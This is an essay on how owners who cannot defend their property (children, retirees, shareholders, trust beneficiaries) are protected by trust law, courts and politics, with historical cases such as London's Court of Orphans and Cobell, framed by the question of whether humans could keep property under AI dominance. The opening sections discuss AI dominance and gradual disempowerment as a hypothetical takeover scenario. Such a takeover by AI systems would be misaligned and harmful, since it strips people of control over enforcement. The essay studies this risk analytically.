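# How children, retirees and minority shareholders keep their property without power, and whether humans could do the same under AI dominance

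## Who keeps property today without force or labour to defend it?

A property claim is a claim that other people will enforce. The owner of a house can live in it, rent it out, sell it or leave it empty because a registrar records the title, a court will order a trespasser out and police officers will carry out the order. An enforcer is anyone who makes others respect a property claim. Some enforcers hold no office, such as a daughter who stops a cousin from emptying her father's bank account, or voters who vote out a government that cut their pensions.

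Most working adults can do something to protect or replace their property without relying on enforcers. A shopkeeper can bolt the door. A nurse can earn more if she loses her savings, and she can strike with other nurses. Passive owners have no such fallback. They are people who own assets but neither manage them nor could defend them by force or by withholding labour, and they have little else in common.

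Children are the clearest case. A six-year-old can inherit a flat or shares but in most legal systems cannot sell them, so a parent or guardian acts instead. An adult can end up in the same position if a court judges them unable to manage their own affairs. A guardian or conservator, usually appointed by a court, manages the affairs of such a child or adult. The court is an odd protector for the adult, because it took away their control of the property and must now make sure nobody else abuses it.

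Retirees are a less exact example of owners without power, because many manage their own money well. But they no longer work, so they can't defend their property by threatening to strike. The clearest example is a retired person who lives on a fund whose managers she has never met.

Minority shareholders may be young, rich and powerful in the rest of their lives, and are passive only towards the company whose shares they hold. Hired managers or a controlling owner (a shareholder with enough votes to decide what the company does) run it, and it does not need the small shareholders' work. People who inherit, finally, often own through a trust, in which a trustee holds legal title to assets and must manage them for a beneficiary. The dead person is even weaker than the beneficiary, yet the trustee follows their instructions, sometimes for generations.

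### What passive owners hold

Together these people hold a great deal of property, and the best figures are American. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, estimates how household wealth is divided between groups in a quarterly series that begins in 1989. According to the Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview*, its staff combine national balance sheets, which give totals for whole sectors of the economy, with a survey of households' assets and debts held every three years. They reconcile the two sources' definitions, interpolate between surveys, and apply each group's share to the national totals. They have to forecast for quarters after the latest survey, so the newest figures are partly projections.

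People over 70 hold 31% of US household wealth, up from 19% in 1989, according to a note by Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo (Fortune, 2025). *We're living in the 'G-shaped economy'* (Ma, 2026) cites the market strategist Ed Yardeni for a larger figure, nearly $90 trillion or about 52% of the total, held by the baby boomers, who were born between 1946 and 1964. That share is too high for retirees alone, because boomers born after 1956 were still under 70 in 2026 and many of them had jobs. But it also leaves out people older than the boomers, who hold another $20 trillion.

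Yardeni thinks that American consumption depends more and more on accumulated retirement wealth and less on wages. Millennials are about as numerous as the boomers and are in their working years, so they are the best placed to withhold their labour, but on Fortune's numbers they held roughly $18 trillion, about a fifth of what the boomers had.

Americans over 70 own a growing share of the country's real estate and stocks. They held 26% of its $48 trillion of real estate in the third quarter of 2025, up from 16.6% two decades earlier, according to *The Oldest Americans Held More Real Estate Wealth Than Ever Before*, by the property broker Redfin. They also held 38.9% of stocks and mutual funds, worth $19.9 trillion, in the second quarter of 2025, up from 18.9% in 1990, according to Voronoi, a site that publishes charts. *The Extraordinary Rise in the Wealth of Older American Households*, a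 working paper covering 1983 to 2022, finds that households aged 75 and over gained relative to all other age groups. It attributes the shift mainly to home ownership, mortgage debt and stocks.

Those assets differ in how plainly they depend on enforcers. An old man can occupy his house, but his shares are an entry in a broker's records. If the broker denied the entry, he would have no physical asset to hold on to.

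Pensions are another large store of wealth, though Americans' pension savings are already counted in their household wealth. Pension assets across the 38 mostly rich countries of the OECD reached $78 trillion at the end of 2025, according to the OECD's *Pensions and insurance*. This includes $7.3 trillion in the reserves of public schemes that otherwise pay current pensions from current contributions. IPE, a trade paper for pension funds, had earlier reported a preliminary count of $70.3 trillion for assets in pension plans. The $78 trillion equals 106% of the countries' GDP, up from 62% in 2001, according to OECD figures in Europa Press' *España, entre los países de la OCDE con menos peso del ahorro*.

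Much of this money belongs to people who still work, but they are also passive owners of it, at least roughly. A bus driver can strike against the bus company, but not against the managers of her pension fund.

The average also combines countries where pensioners depend on assets to very different degrees. Assets held by pension providers come to 201% of GDP in Denmark, 6.2% in Germany and 1.3% in Greece. German and Greek pensioners rely far more on a promise that the state will keep collecting contributions and taxes from other people and paying the money out. For an average earner who started work at 22 in 2024 and completes a full career, the OECD projects a net income after retirement of 63% of earlier income on average across its members. The figure is under 35% in Ireland and Lithuania and 90% or more in the Netherlands, Portugal and Türkiye. Some of that income would come from assets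 and some from promises, in a mix that varies by country.

There is less data on the other passive owners. Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026) reports that a record 33% of US household wealth was in stocks at the end of 2025. Small shareholders' part is lower, since the figure includes founders and families who control the companies they own. Ma reports an estimate by Visa's economists that boomers will pass on about $36 trillion of their $93 trillion to heirs. The estimate leaves out the richest 1% of households and subtracts debts, taxes, gifts to charity and retirement spending. The Federal Reserve sorts households by wealth, income, age, generation, education and race, but not by guardianship, and its figures don't separate a child's savings from the household's total.

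### The retirement comparison

A few people who write about artificial intelligence see owners like these as a precedent. They think humans might one day have roughly the same relationship to AI systems that retirees have to the working population, and might do tolerably well out of it.

AI dominance is a hypothetical state in which AI systems do nearly all productive work and also decide whether to enforce rules. If machines did all the work while humans still ran the courts and the police, people would lose their wages but keep control of enforcement. Under AI dominance they would lose both, and every human owner, however young and capable, would be a passive one. The definition leaves open whether the AI systems wish humans well and how the world reached that state.

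AI could come to dominate through gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence step by step as AI replaces people in the economy, the state and culture, without a sudden takeover. A firm replaces its clerks because software is cheaper, and a tax office replaces its assessors for the same reason, but nobody decides on the sum of these changes. Kulveit's *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) is about the systemic existential risks of such incremental AI development. The difference between gradual and sudden change matters for property because few people would expect their title deeds to count for much in a violent takeover, whereas in a gradual one the deeds, registries and courts would all still exist at every step, with machines doing more of the work.

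The economist Robin Hanson drew the comparison with retirement in 2009. When he asked his students what sort of robots they would like to share the future with, most wanted weak ones that were short-lived, easy to kill and low in status. Experts at a workshop he attended were willing to accept far more capable robots, but mostly agreed that giving them the right values was very important. Hanson thought both groups were focusing on the wrong qualities. He argued that if you had to move to another country, you would hardly look for one whose inhabitants were stupid and sickly, or choose one by surveying their values. You would want neighbours who valued your skills, sold you good things cheaply and kept theft and violence down.

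Hanson then argued that while robots are not vastly more capable than people, humans should want them to be as able and law-abiding as possible, because they will be trading partners. Once robots are vastly more capable, humans will have few skills to sell, and their choice will resemble choosing where to retire. A retiree mostly needs the locals to respect her property, even if they don't value her skills. He hoped that robots would keep the peace with humans through the same law they used among themselves. In that case, human savings could buy a comfortable, if not central, place in a vastly richer world. He acknowledged that large numbers of human immigrants might vote to overturn the laws under which the natives prospered, or might revolt if they were very unhappy.

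Matthew Barnett, who writes on the economics of AI, made a similar argument in January 2025 in an online discussion of Kulveit's text. He first gave the example of the aristocracy, which lost influence to the industrial revolution. He pointed out that individual aristocrats did not necessarily become worse off, because one group in an economy can gain without making another poorer. Ian Turner, another participant, asked what humans would have to trade once machines did nearly everything better. Barnett answered that in a lawful regime people own property as well as their own labour. They can exchange land, businesses and investments for what they need, much as retirees now live comfortably without working.

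He listed savings, investments and government welfare as the sources of a retiree's income. Savings and investments are assets, but welfare is a political promise like Germany's.

Barnett compared humans among AIs to any single person today. Everyone else combined could easily rob or kill you, but you probably do not worry about it, because a legal order protects you. He thought a legal order could protect humans among AIs too, though Turner doubted that it would bind the AIs. Barnett differs slightly from Hanson, who relies on law that the robots would want for their own dealings and that would happen to cover humans too, while Barnett has in mind legal mechanisms designed to protect humans.

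Neither of them set the argument out in numbered steps, but it seems to come to this:

1. Passive owners lack power. They could not defend their property by force, and they have no labour to withhold.
2. Their property is nevertheless secure.
3. What secures it would also work for humans among AIs.
4. So humans could keep their property, and live on it, under AI dominance.

In the first premise, "power" means only force and labour, so it excludes the votes that many passive owners have and the excellent lawyers that some have. The second premise is a claim about the world as it is, and it can be more or less true. Expropriation includes outright seizure by a thief or a government, as well as slower ways of taking an owner's wealth without fair payment, such as changing rules, prices or the number of shares. The third premise can't be assessed until the word "what" in it is defined.

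### Five possible supports

There are at least five candidates. This working list doesn't come from any statute or textbook, and other people might well divide it differently.

The oldest protection is affection for the owner. People who protect someone's property out of affection want nothing in return except for the owner to do well. Most parents do not steal their children's money, and very few refrain because of the law. Affection even leads people to give property to those who have less of it. According to Visa figures reported by Ma, a quarter of American millennial homeowners had their parents' help with the down payment.

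A second reason people protect the property of those who can't defend it is that they expect to be in the same position one day. A 40-year-old judge who protects a pensioner's savings is also preserving a rule she will need herself at 80. The same is true of guardianship rules, since anyone can have a stroke. This motive protects the old more than it protects children, because adults don't expect to be children again.

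Votes and coalitions also protect property. Pensioners are numerous and can punish a government that cuts their income. Owners who are too few or too young to do that may still share an interest with people who have power. For example, bankers and ministers would oppose a rule that let officials confiscate a child's shares because it would threaten their own shares too, and the child would benefit without knowing about the dispute.

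Most people think first of paid enforcement by courts, police, regulators and registrars. This works even if none of the people involved care about the owner. A bailiff enforces a judgment for a stranger, or for someone he dislikes, because it is his job. But someone has to pay him, and someone has to be able to dismiss him if he takes bribes.

The last is that others need the owner's future cooperation. A company that cheats its shareholders will find it harder to sell new shares, and a government that defaults on its bonds will pay more to borrow again. This protects owners who still have something to offer, such as next year's savings. It does nothing for the dead, and much less for an heir whose whole fortune is already in a trust.

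Most passive owners have several of these supports at once, so it is hard to tell which ones protect their property. A retired teacher has children who love her, a vote, younger colleagues who expect pensions of their own, and a court that would hear her case. Any of these might be why her pension arrives every month. We can learn more from owners who lack one or two of these supports, such as a ward without relatives, a child without a vote, or a shareholder in a company that will never need to raise money again.

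## How does trust law protect owners who cannot act?

Suppose a six-year-old girl inherits £200,000 from her grandfather. She has no vote, she will have nothing to offer anyone next year, and her relatives are fond of her but bad with money. Keeping her property then depends mostly on people who are paid to enforce her rights. English judges developed the trust over several centuries for many kinds of owner, and courts in the United States and much of the Commonwealth use it to protect children like her.

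The grandfather is the settlor, the person who puts property into the trust. In his will he leaves the £200,000 to a trustee, perhaps a bank or an old friend, and sets the terms: pay for the girl's schooling, invest the rest, and hand it over when she turns 21. The trustee becomes the legal owner. The trustee's name goes on the bank account and the share register, and a broker can deal with the trustee without the girl's consent. The girl becomes the beneficial owner. She can't give the bank orders, but she has a right to have the money used for her, and a court will compel the trustee to use it that way.

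This split lets an adult sign everything on her behalf, which she cannot do herself. But the adult now controls the money, and she bears the loss if it disappears.

### Why a child cannot watch her trustee

Economists say an agency problem arises whenever one person (the agent) makes decisions that affect another (the principal), and the principal can't fully observe those decisions. In *An Economic Theory of Fiduciary Law*, the legal scholar Robert Sitkoff (2014) traces fiduciary duty to this problem. That duty legally requires someone who manages another's affairs to act loyally and carefully for that person.

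Sitkoff finds that none of the obvious remedies is enough. The principal could take away the agent's discretion, but nobody can write instructions for every future event, and a trustee who isn't allowed to sell a failing investment is not much use. She could watch him, but people often hire an agent because they lack the skill to do the job, and without that skill they can't supervise it well. Results are a poor guide to the agent's work, because a fund can lose value through bad luck. Paying the agent a share doesn't help enough either. In Sitkoff's example, an estate agent on a 5% commission could raise the price of a house by $1,000 with another $100 of effort, but he doesn't because he would receive only $50.

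*An Agency Costs Theory of Trust Law* (Sitkoff, 2004) points out that the trustee of a family trust may neglect what the settlor wanted or what the beneficiaries need. Under the traditional rules, the settlor cannot sue to enforce the terms even while he is alive, so he also has to depend on other people.

A shareholder who distrusts the managers of a listed company can sell her shares. Sitkoff notes that the beneficiaries of a family trust usually have no such exit and can't easily replace a bank that serves as trustee. A child is in an even weaker position because she can't make sense of accounts, can't sue on her own and may not know that the trust exists. In England, adult beneficiaries who together own the whole fund can agree to end the trust and take the money, but a child is too young to give binding agreement.

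Some lawyers think this picture is too dark. Tritt (2011), in *The Limitations of an Economic Agency Cost Theory of Trust Law*, objects that Sitkoff's model treats a family arrangement as a business relationship, leaves out social norms and trust in the ordinary sense, and therefore overstates how much trustees cost their beneficiaries. That seems right about the grandfather's old friend, who would probably look after the girl's money even if no court existed. A court matters more when the friend dies and a stranger takes over.

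### What the trustee owes her

The trustee, not a judge, runs the fund as he thinks best, and the beneficiary can afterwards ask a court to examine what he did. Sitkoff describes the system as deterrence, in which the trustee behaves well because he may have to pay if he doesn't.

The duty of loyalty forbids a trustee to act where his own interest might conflict with the beneficiary's. In its strict form, courts enforce this duty through what American lawyers call the "no further inquiry" rule. If the beneficiary shows that the trustee had an unauthorised personal interest in a transaction, she can have it undone, even if the price was fair or she gained by it.

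Suppose the fund includes a flat worth £150,000, and the trustee buys it from the trust at that price. If the flat is worth £190,000 two years later, the girl, through whoever acts for her, can return the price and take it back. If it has fallen to £120,000, she can let the sale stand. Only the beneficiary has this choice, so the trustee bears the risk of a loss and can't count on keeping any gain, which gives a sensible trustee reason to buy a different flat.

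The duty of care addresses a separate problem, lazy trustees. A court asks what a prudent person would have done in the trustee's place, and it expects more of a professional with special skills. This duty is easier to satisfy than the duty of loyalty, because a careful decision that turns out badly is not a breach.

A trustee must also keep records and give an account of the fund. In *Lord Eldon Redux*, Licht (2017) argues that without full disclosure the bans on conflict and profit would lose their force, because a trustee nearly always knows more than either the beneficiary or the judge. Licht traces the duty to account back to the stewards of medieval English manors and to the Exchequer, the royal finance office. Under the charge and discharge method, an agent accounted for the resources that had passed through his hands, which reassured the lord and let an honest steward prove his honesty.

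A settlor can relax many of these duties in the trust document, but he can't remove them all. In *McNeil v. McNeil*, a Delaware case that Sitkoff discusses, the document stated that no court could review the trustees' decisions, but the judges reviewed them anyway. They reasoned that if a trustee had no enforceable obligation, the settlor would simply have given him the property.

Courts can also limit the damage. A judge can replace a trustee who has seriously misbehaved or become unfit. Many American courts require anyone they appoint to manage a child's money to buy a bond first. The insurer promises to repay stolen money up to a fixed sum, then tries to recover it from the thief. Settlors often excuse the trustees they choose from this requirement to save the premium, so the girl may have no insurer to repay her if the old friend steals.

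### Following the money

The trustee must also keep the £200,000 apart from his own money and label it as the trust's. This is one of the girl's strongest protections.

Suppose the trustee takes £50,000 from the fund and buys shares in his own name, and the shares rise to £80,000. The girl's side shows that her money paid for the shares, which is called tracing. She can then claim the shares, worth £80,000, though she lost only £50,000. If the shares had fallen to £30,000, she could take them and claim the missing £20,000 from the trustee personally.

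Sitkoff explains why a trustee must give up any gain as well as repair the loss. If he only had to repair the loss, he could borrow from the fund without permission whenever he saw a good investment, repay the money and keep the profit. Because he can't lawfully keep the profit, he has a reason to disclose the opportunity to the beneficiary first and negotiate for a share.

Now suppose he goes bankrupt. He has £100,000 of his own and owes other people £450,000. The £150,000 still in the fund doesn't count as his in a bankruptcy, so his creditors can't take it or the shares. The girl keeps £230,000 in all, and the creditors divide his £100,000.

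Tracing fails, though, if nothing is left to trace. If he lost the £50,000 at a casino and she can't recover it from the casino, she joins the other creditors with a claim for £50,000. The creditors are now owed £500,000 in total, so the £100,000 pays each of them 20% of their claim, and she gets £10,000. An innocent buyer can also defeat her claim to a particular asset. If the trustee sells her shares to someone who pays for them and doesn't know about the trust, the buyer keeps the shares and she has to trace the sale money.

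### The boy and the market lease

The best-known case on trustees' profits, *Keech v. Sanford*, was about a child. According to the report, which judy.legal dates to 31 October 1726, a man who held a lease of the profits of a market left his estate to a trustee for the child. Before the lease ran out, the trustee asked the landlord to renew it for the boy. The landlord refused because there were no goods on the premises to seize for unpaid rent, and a child could not make a binding promise to pay. The trustee then took the new lease for himself.

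The trustee had stolen nothing, and the landlord was unwilling to renew the lease for the boy. Lord Chancellor King still ordered the trustee to transfer the lease to the boy and hand over the profits he had made since the renewal. King admitted that it might seem hard for the trustee to be "the only person of all mankind who might not have the lease", according to the judgment reproduced in Casemine's *Keech v. Sandford*. But he thought the consequences of letting trustees take such leases were "very obvious".

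King didn't spell out his reasoning, but presumably he meant that a trustee who stands to gain from a landlord's refusal has little reason to argue with it, and that nobody else would know how hard he had argued. King also ordered that the trustee should not bear the cost of the promises he had made in the lease, so the trustee lost only his profit.

The decree assigned the lease "to the infant", so the boy was probably still a child and an adult had sued for him. Some later accounts say instead that he sued after he had grown up.

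English courts remain about as strict. In a case decided in March 2025, three professionals had taken for themselves a business opportunity they were supposed to secure for their companies. Taylor Wessing's *Rukhadze and others (Appellants) v Recovery Partners GP Ltd and another (Respondents)* (2025) puts their profits at $179 million. They kept a quarter as payment for their work and had to surrender $134 million. They asked the UK Supreme Court to soften the rule. All seven justices declined, though three disagreed with the majority's reasoning, according to Mondaq's *Supreme Court confirms fiduciary must account even for profits*. The victims were companies with good lawyers, so judges evidently apply the rule to protect capable owners as well as helpless ones.

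### Is the loyalty rule too strict?

John Langbein (2005), in *Questioning the Trust Law Duty of Loyalty*, argues that American courts should drop the "no further inquiry" rule. He accepts the duty of loyalty itself, but its purpose is to benefit the beneficiary, and a rule that cancels deals regardless of their merits will sometimes cancel one that was good for her. Worse, a cautious trustee won't propose such a deal in the first place.

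In *Boardman v Phipps*, an English case of the 1960s, a family trust held a minority stake in a badly run company. The trust's solicitor and one of the beneficiaries bought most of the other shares with their own money and reorganised the business, which raised the value of the trust's stake as well as their own. The House of Lords, by three to two, made them give up their profit because they had relied on information and opportunities gained while acting for the trust. The judges allowed them generous payment for their work, but the ruling may still discourage other solicitors from pursuing such opportunities.

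Langbein calls the strict rule "*Bleak House* law", after Dickens's novel about an endless lawsuit. English judges settled the rule in the early 19th century, when their Court of Chancery was very bad at finding facts. Lawyers had to write their questions to a witness in advance and could put them only once. Witnesses did not testify at a trial, so nobody cross-examined them. Until 1813 the Lord Chancellor was the only judge, and he had many other duties. Lord Eldon, as Lord Chancellor, said in 1803 that no court could discover the truth in most such cases. It made some sense for such a court to ban every suspicious deal.

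Langbein argues that modern courts can order documents to be produced and have trustees cross-examined, and that modern trustees keep written records. Other parts of the law already tolerate conflicts of interest. In many American states a wife may decide whether to end her husband's life support although she is his heir, because legislators judged that she probably knows his wishes best. Company law once had the same strict rule against conflicts and gave it up. Trust law has so many exceptions, including ones that let banks deposit trust money with themselves, that Langbein thinks it is less strict in practice than it sounds. He would still presume that a conflicted deal was improper, but would let it stand if the trustee proved that he had acted prudently and in the beneficiary's best interest.

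Advisor Perspectives' *John Langbein Awarded the Frankel Fiduciary Prize* (2019) describes a talk in which Langbein called the duty of loyalty the most fundamental rule of trust law and complained that people routinely compromise it.

Melanie Leslie, another legal scholar, answered Langbein in *In Defense of the No Further Inquiry Rule* (*William & Mary Law Review*, Volume 47, Issue 2, 2005). One good argument for the strict rule is that it does not have to stop a good deal, because the trustee can disclose his interest to a judge beforehand and ask for approval. Langbein thinks this procedure supports his own view, since the judge decides by asking what is best for the beneficiary. But it also means that much of the dispute is about the cost of asking first, which is a serious objection for a £5,000 transaction and a weak one for a £5 million transaction.

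The other concerns what a court can find out. As Licht reads him, Lord Eldon worried that a trustee learns things in his post that he might never disclose. Cross-examination helps only if the questioner suspects something. Langbein replies that it is odd to ignore the merits of an open transaction because some other trustee might have hidden something. That is a fair reply when the beneficiary is an adult who reads her statements and can hire a valuer. It is much weaker for the six-year-old, because disclosure and records don't help her unless somebody reads them. Under Langbein's rule, her side might also have to pay experts to argue about what a flat was worth nine years ago. *Self Dealing Trustees and the Exoneration Clause* (2020) quotes an old justification that applies directly to her, which is that a strict rule removes the motive for fraud and protects people whose property others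 manage because of their infancy or infirmity.

Langbein's rule might be justified for capable adults and the old rule for everyone else, but a family trust often has both kinds of beneficiary.

### Who sues for a child

Someone has to enforce these rights in court, and a child needs an adult to do it for her. An adult who brings a claim in a child's name is traditionally called a "next friend", and in England is now called a "litigation friend". A court can also appoint a guardian ad litem to look after a child's interests in one lawsuit. A co-trustee or replacement trustee can also sue to recover what a fellow trustee or predecessor took.

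A parent is the natural person to bring a claim for a child. This works badly if the parent is the trustee or is married to the trustee, and courts won't knowingly appoint someone whose interests conflict with the child's. In England, the person who brings the claim must also normally promise to pay any legal costs the child is ordered to pay, so an aunt who suspects the trustee of wrongdoing risks her own savings by suing.

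If nobody comes forward on a child's behalf, the last resort is for the child to sue as an adult. Time limits for lawsuits generally don't start to run against children until they come of age, and England sets no fixed limit on a claim to recover trust property from the trustee who still has it. The girl could sue at 25 over something that happened when she was seven. But she would first have to find out about it, and by then the trustee may be dead or penniless.

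### When the child earns the money

These protections apply to property that somebody has put in trust. For a long time they did not cover a child's wages, because American common law entitled parents to what their minor children earned.

Jackie Coogan became famous as a small boy beside Charlie Chaplin in *The Kid* (1921) and earned an estimated $3 million or more before he grew up. In 1938, aged 23, he sued his mother and stepfather for the money and recovered about $126,000. California's legislature responded in 1939 with the Coogan law, which allowed a judge who approved a child actor's contract to order that part of the pay be saved. Many contracts never went before a judge, and the law did nothing for those children. Since 2000 the earnings have belonged to the child, and the employer must pay 15% of gross earnings into a trust account that stays locked until the child turns 18.

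The later version is better mainly because the studio pays the child's 15% before the parents see the money, and the studio's payroll department has nothing to gain by keeping it. The other 85% also belongs to the child, but it usually passes through the parents' hands.

When parents film their children for online videos, the platform pays the parents, and there is no studio to set aside money for the child. In 2023 Illinois became the first state to pass a law for these children, and it took effect in July 2024. It applies when a child under 16 appears in at least 30% of a video maker's output over 30 days. The parents must then put part of the gross earnings in trust, in proportion to how much the child appears. If she is on screen throughout a video, her share is at least half of what it earned. California passed a similar law in 2024 and extended Coogan accounts to children who make online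 content themselves. In 2025 Minnesota barred children under 14 from the work.

The Illinois parents measure the child's appearances, keep the records and make the deposits. If they cheat, the law lets the child sue them. Coogan was 23 and a celebrity when he sued, and most of his money was already gone.

### What the system needs

Taking away a trustee's profit may not be enough to deter him from cheating. Suppose he can use the girl's money to make £30,000 and put the principal back before anyone looks. If the chance of discovery is one in two and a court merely takes the profit, he makes £15,000 on average by cheating. An extra penalty of £30,000 would reduce that to zero. If the chance is one in ten, the extra penalty has to be £270,000. Sitkoff acknowledges that a cunning trustee may expect to keep his profits secret, and sees American courts' willingness to award punitive damages as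 a partial answer. Prison and professional disgrace add to the deterrent, but a trustee who has no money or licence and can flee abroad has little to fear from most of these penalties.

Somebody also has to be willing to sue. An aunt who sues for a child as next friend gains nothing except the child's welfare, so this legal protection often starts with affection. Her lawyer charges a fee, which may come out of the fund, and a small fund may not justify a lawsuit.

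The court also has to be honest. A modern judge draws the same salary whoever wins, so neither the trustee nor the child can offer her much without committing a crime. English judges and their officials had less reason to be impartial in the 1720s. The masters in Chancery, senior officials who held litigants' money while cases dragged on, bought their posts from the Lord Chancellor. Some lost litigants' money in speculation, including funds that belonged to widows, orphans and people with friends in Parliament. In 1725 the House of Lords convicted the Lord Chancellor, the Earl of Macclesfield, of corruption. His successor, Lord King, decided the case of the boy and the market lease the following year.

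## What happens when the guardian is the government?

Under trust law, a judge supervises the trustee, but in 17th-century London the same people did both jobs for the children of the city's citizens. The lord mayor and aldermen governed the City of London, the old centre of the capital, and also sat as the Court of Orphans, which protected children's inheritances. By 1683 the City's treasury owed orphans £518,000 that it couldn't pay.

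### How London borrowed from its orphans

London's Court of Orphans dealt with the families of freemen, members of the City's trade companies with full civic rights. When a freeman died leaving children under 21, custom gave a third of his estate to his widow and a third to the children, and let him leave the rest as he liked. "Orphan" meant a fatherless child, whose mother could still be alive (Ayres 2023, *Women in London's Court of Orphans, 1660-1720*).

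The rules for private guardians were strict. According to London Metropolitan Archives' *Court of Orphans, City of London*, the executor had to report the death and produce an inventory. A guardian who kept the child's money had to promise to pay it over in full, and at least three other people had to guarantee the promise. From 1492 the court called in the guarantors during Lent to check that they could still pay. It could fine or imprison guardians who disobeyed.

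An executor could instead deposit the money in the chamber, the City's treasury, which paid 4% or 5% interest, though nobody stood surety for the City. Guardians spent the interest on the children's food, clothes and schooling. The City's treasurer, called the chamberlain, held the orphans' money, and at one time chamberlains could keep the profit they made on it, according to London Metropolitan Archives.

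Leaving the money with a guardian had its own risks. *The role of women in the Court of Orphans* (Ayres, 2022) describes a merchant's widow, Abigail Hodilow, who kept her infant son's share, with her father and two other men as guarantors. She died in 1675 owing the boy £151. But only one of six such widows whose inventories Ayres examined died insolvent, and a child whose mother did could still turn to the guarantors.

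The City mixed the deposits with its own money, which a trustee must not do. It spent them, and as its finances got worse, it also used orphans' money to pay the interest, according to History of Parliament's *London Orphans' Debt 1685-95*.

Historians disagree about why the money ran out. Their explanations include royal demands, rebuilding after the Great Fire of 1666 and an outdated tax system. In an account published in 1691, the City of London blamed wars, the fire and executors who had begged it to pay interest on money that should only have been a deposit, and denied any waste. *The Orphan's Case*, a petition from 1692 or soon after, blamed the City for paying for repairs to streets and public buildings from the chamber, when by custom it should have taxed citizens' personal wealth. If that is right, the orphans' inheritances had kept other Londoners' taxes down.

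The aldermen had a reason to be careful. They were freemen themselves, so any of them might die and leave children to the court, as a pamphlet of 1690 reminded them. But an alderman in good health gained from low taxes every year, and his own children would lose only if he died at the wrong time.

### Eleven years of petitions

The City defaulted in September 1683, owing just over £600,000 in all, and the next year it cut its interest rate from 4% to 2.5%. But by 1691, according to its own figures, it had spent £10,673 paying off every orphan whose claim was £55 or less. It had also paid £97,250 in interest to orphans and others, or roughly 2% a year on the debt.

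The first printed petitions, in 1685, described young men who had finished apprenticeships but couldn't afford to set up in trade, young women with thousands of pounds in the chamber who had gone into domestic service, and widows who were close to begging. Ayres shows that women did much of the campaigning. In December 1687 widows and orphans complained so loudly at the Guildhall, the City's headquarters, that the orphans' solicitors refused to appear beside them.

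In 1691 the House of Lords received a petition from "1400 distressed orphans". Eleven people signed it, six of them women. One of the women was Edith Stanton, a glover's widow in her early sixties. She later owned £200 of orphans' money that she had bought from her son, possibly to give him the capital to start work.

Speculators had also bought claims cheaply from orphans who couldn't wait to be paid. Earlier historians suspected that these speculators were behind much of the campaign. Ayres accepts that they took part, but she traced three of the men who signed the 1691 petition and found that all had been orphans under the court.

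*The Orphan's Case* shows how awkward it was to complain about a guardian who also governed the city. The petitioners hoped to be paid without offending "our Guardians, so as to make them our Enemies". They went through the City's annual budget of £9,036, argued that £5,654 was enough, and offered to let it have £6,000. Early in 1693 the City told its solicitor to find out who had written a pamphlet accusing it of embezzling the deposits.

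Several bills, including a government bill in 1685, failed because the parliamentary session ended before they could pass. The dispute also became partisan. Whigs dominated the court of aldermen and supported the City, while Tories dominated the City's larger council and supported the orphans. A 1693 bill would have limited the City's running costs to £10,000 a year and put all its surplus income towards the debt. The two sides deadlocked in committee that March.

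The Act that passed in March 1694 no longer required the City to sell large amounts of valuable land, which probably removed the Whigs' main objection. It also passed partly because the City, which was the orphans' debtor, liked this version and paid the Speaker of the Commons, Sir John Trevor, a bribe of 1,000 guineas to ease it through. When the bribe came out a year later, the Commons expelled Trevor, along with John Hungerford, who had chaired the committee on the bill and taken 20 guineas.

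### What the orphans got back

By 1694 the City owed £747,000, about two thirds of it to orphans. *An Act for Relief of the Orphans and other Creditors* (British History Online) required the City to add unpaid interest to each claim, at 5% a year up to Christmas 1683 and 3% a year for the next ten years, minus whatever it had already paid. The City then had to pay 4% a year on the total forever. In return, the Act cancelled the original debt.

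Suppose a girl had £300 in the chamber at Christmas 1683 and received £60 in interest over the next ten years. Interest at 3% for those years came to £90, so the Act added the unpaid £30 to her £300 and promised her £13 4s a year. She could sell this claim, but she could not demand the £330. The new Bank of England was lending to the government at 8% that year, and an investor who could get 8% would have paid only about £165 for the girl's income. Interest rates later fell, so people who could wait to sell did better.

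Ayres reads a 1695 certificate as showing that one creditor, Ann Wright, got back her full £600 plus about £94 in interest. That is hard to reconcile with the cancelled debt. The City may have repaid her from a new orphan's deposit, as the Act allowed, or the certificate may only record what the City owed her.

Other people paid for much of the settlement. The City's lands had to provide £8,000 a year towards an interest bill of about £30,000. More money came from a £2,000 tax on inhabitants, duties on coal and wine, and fees of 2s 6d from each new apprentice and 5s from each new freeman. Fatherless boys who became apprentices in London also paid the fee, which went towards their own compensation.

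The Act also gave creditors powers that the orphans had lacked. Executors no longer had to put money in the chamber, even if City custom or the court required it. Anyone could inspect the fund's accounts free of charge between nine and noon. If an official misused the money, a creditor could sue him and make him forfeit three times the amount.

Even so, the City could keep up to £2,000 a year for its own expenses for the first seven years, and the fund fell short of the promised interest until after 1710, when a child who was ten at the default would have been at least 37. Growing coal revenue eventually covered the interest, and the City cleared the debt in 1832. The duties also helped fund other projects, including Blackfriars Bridge and a prison. In 1818 Sir William Curtis, who spoke for the City in the Commons, said he wanted to rename the Orphans' Fund because people thought "we are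 running away with all the orphans money", according to Hansard.

### Native American trust accounts

In 1887 the US Congress began to divide tribal reservations into plots for individual Native Americans. The federal government kept legal title to the plots as trustee. It leased many of them to ranchers, loggers and oil companies, and was supposed to put the income into an account for each owner. As owners died and their heirs multiplied, some plots ended up with hundreds of owners.

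The government owed these people the ordinary duties of a trustee, including the duty to account. But its records were so poor that many owners could not find out what they had or whether a tenant had paid. Elouise Cobell, a banker and member of the Blackfeet tribe in Montana, spent years asking officials for an explanation. In 1996 she sued for a full accounting on behalf of about 300,000 account holders.

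The government could not produce one. In 1999 a federal judge, Royce Lamberth, held the secretaries of the interior and the treasury in contempt for failing to hand over documents. The Treasury also destroyed 162 boxes of records during the case. Lamberth criticised the Department of the Interior so harshly that in 2006 an appeals court, at the government's request, gave the case to another judge.

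In 2008 the new judge, James Robertson, decided that a proper accounting was impossible with the money Congress was willing to spend. He awarded the account holders $455.6 million, while they had asked for about $47 billion. The gap arose partly because nobody could reconstruct the accounts. Courts usually resolve doubts against a trustee who has kept no records, but here that could have cost taxpayers tens of billions of dollars. An appeals court set aside the award in 2009.

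The two sides settled the case, by then called *Cobell v. Salazar*, that December, and Congress approved the deal in 2010. Of the $3.4 billion total, only about $1.5 billion was for the account holders' claims. Most of the other $1.9 billion was to buy small shares of land for tribes, at a fair price, from owners who wanted to sell. That money paid owners for their land and did not compensate them for missing rent. Cobell died in 2011, and the first payments, of $1,000 each, went out in December 2012.

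### The Osage guardians

The Osage of Oklahoma kept the oil and gas under their reservation as common property. A 1906 law divided the income into 2,229 equal shares, called headrights. By the mid-1920s a single headright could bring in more than $13,000 a year, a very large income at the time.

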